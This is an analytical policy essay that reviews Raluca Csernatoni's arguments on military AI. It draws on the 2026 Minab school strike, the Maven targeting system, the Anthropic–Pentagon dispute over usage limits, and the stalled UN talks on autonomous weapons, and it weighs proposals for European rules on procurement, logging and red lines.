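On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Csernatoni's commentary, published in April, does not mention the school, so the case is a fair test of her argument.

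Most public knowledge of what caused the strike on the Iranian primary school comes from unnamed officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg and other American media. Military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although commercial satellite images had long shown otherwise and by 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The planners may never have seen the warning, so it is safer to say that they missed it than that they ignored it.

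American officers combine intelligence and plan strikes in the Maven Smart System, which uses AI. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site among the first day's targets and that it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. EconoTimes relays that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site.

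Other officials blamed people. Gizmodo, relaying the New York Times, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school as a target and passed the information to Central Command, and that officials thought AI an "unlikely" cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers had little reason to doubt the record unless somebody compared new satellite images with old ones. The two accounts are compatible, since people probably created the error and failed to correct it for years, and others then relied on software to catch it.

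Nobody has shown that the United States would have spared the school without Maven, or established how long anyone spent reviewing the site. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure does not show what Claude contributed to the targeting of the school. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. Central Command received the investigators' findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October, according to EconoTimes, and unnamed sources told Bloomberg that senior officials planned to wait until after the US midterm elections.

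The strike on the school in Minab supports Csernatoni's warning about compressed timetables and excessive trust. It fits less well with her account of the fog of war as an excess of information, because the planners faced the older problem of missing information. They lacked one fact about the school, which a colleague had written down seven years earlier. Ten minutes spent reading the same outdated record would probably have led to the same strike.

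### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Csernatoni argues that the old fog of war left the chain of responsibility intact, whereas AI divides agency among developers, data engineers, procurement officials, operators and commanders "until responsibility disappears". The person in the loop becomes like a signature on a document, legally traceable but irrelevant to its content. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, similarly told Brumfiel that if a targeting system fails, the fault might lie with the analyst who accepted the recommendation, the programmers, or the intelligence officers who gathered the training data.

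Opaque software can make this worse. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) warn that black-box systems may hamper investigations into alleged violations of humanitarian law. At Minab, however, investigators seem to have traced much of the failure through ordinary records, and the larger obstacle has been official silence. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the US administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

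The contrast with earlier wars is also overstated, because chains of responsibility could be long and hard to untangle then too. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers misidentified the building and military databases failed to reveal the mistake.

People remain legally responsible when they use AI in targeting. Dorsey pointed out on Europe Inside Out that a commander who decides to deploy a technology is "on the hook for its effects", and that only humans can bear responsibility. The practical danger is that the wrong person is held responsible. An analyst who followed a twenty-second protocol has approved the target, while the officers who wrote the protocol and the officials who bought the system without asking what it would check are further from the strike and harder to blame.

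### Prohibition, pause and procurement

In 2024 Csernatoni called for an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems, arguing that lethal action should always be carried out by a person exercising judgement and meaningful control. Her 2026 argument concerns systems in which a person still approves the strike. A ban on weapons that attack without further human action would not cover Lavender, Gospel or Maven. It could even encourage armies to keep a nominal reviewer in order to comply.

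Her reason for the ban does apply to these systems. In 2024 she was already warning that speed, complexity and opacity were making human control less meaningful. She needs a standard for the quality of the decision, regardless of the machine involved, and the commentary moves towards one. There she calls for the "deliberative pause", the time a person needs to evaluate and override a recommendation. She writes that some targeting cycles must remain slow and that military doctrine should treat the pause as a strategic asset.

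Csernatoni sees this as a task for Europe because of how the United States has acted. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guardrails against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. She took this to mean that Washington regards such limits as obstacles to innovation. She also wants Europe to keep experimenting, and acknowledges that adversaries will field these systems regardless.

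The commentary gives no rule for choosing which cycles to slow down. Missile defence cannot wait, and she praises AI for making it faster. One possible test is to compare the harm a delay would cause with the harm a mistake would cause. The building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so another day of checking would have done very little harm. An incoming missile leaves only seconds to decide, and an interceptor usually endangers fewer civilians than the missile would. A commander would most need guidance on cases between these two, such as a mobile rocket launcher near an apartment block.

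A pause also meets only one of Bode's four conditions. To be useful, it has to come with a task, such as checking the date of the last satellite image, searching other databases for conflicting reports or consulting a civilian-harm specialist. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the strike.

Under the approach Dorsey calls "lawful by design", states would require companies to show that a system complies with the law before buying it, instead of buying it off the shelf and asking afterwards. The legal work would continue through testing, deployment and retirement. The approach also calls for interfaces that keep the operator in control, doctrine that matches the law, and continuous training. On Europe Inside Out, she also rejected the argument that machine speed makes precautions unfeasible, because the rules exist to protect civilians. Csernatoni agreed that safeguards should come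 in at the design stage.

This proposal would have been useful at Minab. Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and Palantir says that this was not its job. A purchasing contract could have settled this by requiring the software to show the age of each record and block any recommendation that nobody had recently verified. The requirement would not have made anyone update the database, but it might have revealed that the intelligence was out of date.

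Some lawyers are more optimistic about targeting software. Mimran told AFCEA that developers could build distinction and proportionality into a targeting system. Persi Paoli and colleagues also think AI could improve legal compliance by supporting detailed proportionality assessments. But Dorsey warns that if a military defines combatants too broadly, its developers will code that definition into the system, which will then repeat the error at machine speed. A source who worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that the training data for "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers.

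Procurement also comes before a war, and commanders can change the rules once the fighting starts. The Israeli officers said Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until the army approved its lists for general use two weeks into the war. A test passed years earlier would not have prevented that order, but Dorsey's continuing checks might have, provided someone outside the chain of command could enforce them.

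## Gaps in European governance and proposals for closing them

No EU body checks how an army uses targeting software, but several European rules apply before the software reaches the army. A hypothetical example helps show where each one stops applying. A European company sells a language model that offices use to summarise documents. A defence contractor adapts the model to read intelligence reports and rank possible targets. A ministry buys the adapted model for its army, whose officers approve each strike.

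### From office software to a strike

As long as the company offers the model for general use, the AI Act requires it to document the model and, if the model is among the most capable, to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission enforces these duties. The contractor's version falls under the Act's military exclusion because the contractor builds it exclusively for an army. The Act therefore does not require the contractor to measure how often the software ranks a civilian as a target.

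If the contractor applied to the EU's European Defence Fund, it would have to explain, as part of the ethics procedure, how people keep control of the software. A contractor using its own money or a national grant would not face this requirement. The Fund also does not decide how an army uses the finished product.

The ministry can best set conditions when it buys the software, and EU law contributes little at that stage. The defence procurement directive of 2009 mainly concerns fair competition between suppliers, and governments can set it aside to protect essential security interests. The ministry decides whether the contract requires the software to flag old intelligence. The government may also have to carry out a weapons review under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, though whether this duty covers software that only recommends targets is debatable. Each government reviews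 its own purchases without outside inspection.

To sell to a foreign army, the contractor needs an export licence from its own government. EU governments have agreed binding criteria for arms exports, one of which concerns the buyer's respect for international humanitarian law. But each government applies the criteria itself, and no EU institution can grant or refuse the licence. A foreign army might also buy the original office model, which may not need a licence, and adapt it at home.

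Once officers use the software in war, humanitarian law binds them and their commanders. Military lawyers, prosecutors and national courts enforce it. The International Criminal Court can prosecute war crimes within its jurisdiction if national authorities are unwilling or unable to. Courts and prosecutors act after an attack and depend on evidence that armies control. No EU rule requires an army to record what the software recommended, which data it used or how long an officer spent on the decision.

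Csernatoni's claim that Brussels regulates civilian AI under one logic and builds up defence under another describes the development stage well, since most legal duties disappear when the same model's purpose changes. The claim is less accurate for EU funding, where the ethics procedure brings some of the civilian concern for rights into defence. It is of little help in understanding procurement, export and use, because national governments control those and may have strict rules of their own. A more practical gap is the lack of a common rule requiring anyone to pass information from one stage to the next, so the officer who approves a strike may not know the software's error rate even if the developer does.

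### The case for European rules

In 2024 Csernatoni called the argument for filling these gaps with purely national rules "increasingly feeble". She argued that governments need to coordinate because the effects of military AI cross national borders, and that the EDF already shows member states can work together on complex defence problems.

The cross-border argument is strong for exports and joint operations. One country's software may suggest a target that another country's aircraft attacks, and the two countries may have different standards for checking targets. However, most EU countries would fight a large war through NATO, alongside the United States, Britain and Turkey. Csernatoni does not explain why the EU would be better than NATO for agreeing common rules. One possible answer is that the EU can make binding law and attach conditions to its funding.

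The EDF is weaker evidence because governments gain from joint funding, whereas common rules on the use of AI would take some control away from them. Under the Fund, their companies receive grants, and governments still decide what to buy and where to export. The legal basis also differs. The EU based the Fund on its powers over industry and research, which allowed governments to adopt it by qualified majority. Rules on how armies fight would fall under foreign and security policy, where a single government can usually block a decision.

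The Fund shows that all 27 governments will accept a limit on what their common money pays for, as they did with autonomous weapons. This is a useful precedent for conditions on EU grants and loans, but a weak one for regulating national armies.

### Foreign suppliers and the Anthropic dispute

In her texts from the summer of 2026, Csernatoni also argues for European action because foreign companies and governments may otherwise set the terms. In June she cited estimates that the EU imports around 80 percent of its digital infrastructure and that a large majority of the foundation models in use are not European. European armed forces also often depend on American platforms, satellite navigation and data systems. She considers this dependence efficient in a stable alliance but a weakness in a more coercive world, where a supplier can impose conditions or change access.

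The 80 percent figure is not specific to defence, so it does not show how much of an army's targeting software is foreign. But there are military examples, such as the version of Palantir's Maven that NATO's operational command bought in 2025.

Csernatoni wants Europe to have leverage, meaning the ability to keep operating and making decisions when supplies tighten or a provider becomes unreliable. She does not want Europe to make everything itself, which she calls neither affordable nor desirable. She wants the EU's security strategy to identify where defence needs European computing power, which sensitive functions require European models, and where a trusted partner is still the better option. For the targeting program in the example, leverage might mean that the army keeps a copy of the model on its own servers or can switch to a second supplier.

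The main case in the July paper is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that in February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded that the company give the military unrestricted access to its Claude models or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic would not drop its limits on fully autonomous lethal targeting and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and within hours awarded a military contract to its competitor OpenAI.

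Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Europeans cannot rely on an American supplier's safeguards, because Washington may press the company to relax them. They want Europe to write its own conditions into contracts and to monitor the systems it uses. Companies also change their terms for their own reasons. OpenAI, for example, lifted its explicit bans on military uses and weapons development in January 2024, as Csernatoni noted that year.

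A supplier's limits may not cover the most relevant use. A program that recommends targets to an officer would not violate either limit that Anthropic defended, and Claude reportedly ran inside Maven during the war against Iran.

American courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different procurement rule. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic petitioned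 the appeals court again on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court was likely to rehear the case.

The majority in Washington accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing national security functions. Csernatoni has a similar worry, that a supplier can change what a model does after an army has come to rely on it. The Pentagon responded by excluding Anthropic and turning to another American company, which would be harder for a European ministry with fewer alternatives.

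Governments can cut off access as well. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an American export directive that required Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, which in effect disabled them for every customer. Their description was out of date when the paper appeared on 6 July, because the US Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode still supports the argument about dependence, because Europeans lost access through a decision they had no part in. But American customers lost access too, so the episode does not show that the US government would deliberately cut off its allies.

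Csernatoni and Pawlak also argue that EU rules focus too much on the companies that develop AI and too little on the organisations that deploy it. A check before sale cannot show how a system will behave once it has new data and tools. They call for monitoring during use, logs of the system's actions, incident reports and the power to suspend it. They are writing about autonomous agents in cybersecurity, but logs would also supply the missing record of what the targeting program recommended. It is less clear who would inspect those logs, because the paper gives an important role to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has no authority over national armies.

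### A dual-use framework with risk tiers

In 2024 and again in 2025, Csernatoni proposed an EU framework for dual-use and military AI. She wanted it to draw on the AI Act, which bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems and leaves most others largely unregulated. A military version might put a program that orders spare parts in the lowest tier and software that scores people as targets near the top. This would sort systems by risk, which her wide definition of military AI does not do.

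Csernatoni does not say which uses belong in which tier, or whether the framework would forbid anything besides lethal autonomous weapons. Its legal basis is also unsettled, because the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, while the treaties leave national security to the member states. Enforcement could be even harder, because the enforcer would need access to classified systems and the authority to stop an army from using them.

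National sovereignty is a serious objection for reasons beyond the treaties. National governments, unlike the Commission, send soldiers into danger and answer to voters if a rule leaves those soldiers badly protected. Governments near Russia may also accept risks that more distant ones would not.

The EU could respect this by starting with a shared classification that ministries adopt voluntarily and making it binding only for projects that receive EU money. Negotiators could write this requirement into the planned European Competitiveness Fund. It would not cover systems that governments pay for themselves, but the classification would still give governments a common vocabulary for comparing risks.

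### Leadership in REAIM and the United Nations

Csernatoni's 2024 article also called on the EU to lead international efforts, and discussed three initiatives from 2023. The first REAIM summit was held in February, and as it closed, the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. In December, UN members voted for a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons.

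Csernatoni described REAIM as a bottom-up, less politicised process that involved more than governments, and the American declaration as a top-down response to China. None of the three created binding rules, and she found their shared norms watered down or abstract.

The article does not specify which obligations the EU should seek or what it should do if other powers refuse them. It explains why compliance is difficult to verify but does not propose a way to do so. OpenAI had suggested an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. But people can copy an AI model far more easily than a nuclear weapon, and an inspector may struggle to tell civilian from military use.

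The great powers have since become less cooperative. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, a commentary for the European think tank ECDPM, reports that the United States and China both refused to sign a declaration at the latest REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, even though it was not binding. Pearson also describes a recent non-binding UN General Assembly resolution that covers military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons, a broader discussion that Csernatoni had asked for.

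In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Fifty states, including Ireland, France, Germany and Italy, had called for a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The Irish-led group wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. These European governments were already leading, but as part of a wider coalition rather than as an EU bloc.

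The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night in an account sympathetic to a treaty. At around two in the morning, delegates were considering a draft to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

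The conference agreed to start developing rules but did not decide whether they would be binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted that governments had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by 2026. Even a binding text on autonomous weapons might not cover the targeting program in the example, because an officer approves each strike.

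Løvold concludes that governments serious about legal rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Willing states did this in 1997, when they agreed a ban on anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. Many countries gave up the weapon, but five EU members that border Russia have recently left the treaty, arguing that they need to be able to use mines for their defence. A ban on autonomous weapons that did not bind Russia could come under the same pressure.

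Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. There is a good case for this position, because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires commanders to verify their targets, and a government that ignores these duties might ignore a new treaty too. This argument works well against a treaty that only restates principles but less well against technical requirements, because the duty to take feasible precautions sets no maximum age for a satellite image and does not expressly require a log of software recommendations. Governments could agree on such requirements without a treaty by putting the same text into their military manuals and contracts.

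### Red lines from research to military doctrine

In April 2026 Csernatoni called for "enforceable red lines at the European level" that would apply throughout the life of an AI system, from innovation and development to procurement, export controls and military doctrine. This proposal fits the example better than her others, because a limit set during development would still apply when an army bought or used the software.

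Csernatoni does not list the red lines in the commentary. One could be the ban on lethal autonomous weapons that she called for earlier. Another could be her demand for enough time to override a recommendation, but it would be difficult to turn that into a rule a court could apply. She also does not say who would enforce the red lines. The Commission can withhold EU money and national authorities can refuse export licences, but governments write their own military doctrine. They could unanimously agree on a common doctrine, but the EU's Court of Justice probably could not enforce it because it has very limited jurisdiction over foreign and security policy.

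In the July paper, Csernatoni and Pawlak propose a more concrete rule for autonomous cyber operations. High-risk deployments would require political approval and a documented risk assessment, instead of being left to operational discretion or a supplier's promises. If the rule were applied to targeting software, a minister would find it harder to blame the analyst who followed a bad procedure. A minister could still sign a poor assessment, so someone independent would have to review it.

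Military planners have good reason to fear losing an advantage to an enemy that does not accept the same red lines. Csernatoni recognises this problem but does not say what should happen when a red line would make Europe lose a military advantage.

Some rules would hinder military operations more than others. Keeping a log or displaying the age of a record would hardly slow an officer down, but a compulsory delay could let a mobile missile launcher escape. Governments could introduce the least disruptive requirements first and test longer pauses in exercises. They would also have to decide what to do in a coalition with the United States, where an American target list might arrive without the records that European rules required. European officers would then have to check the targets again or refuse to strike them.
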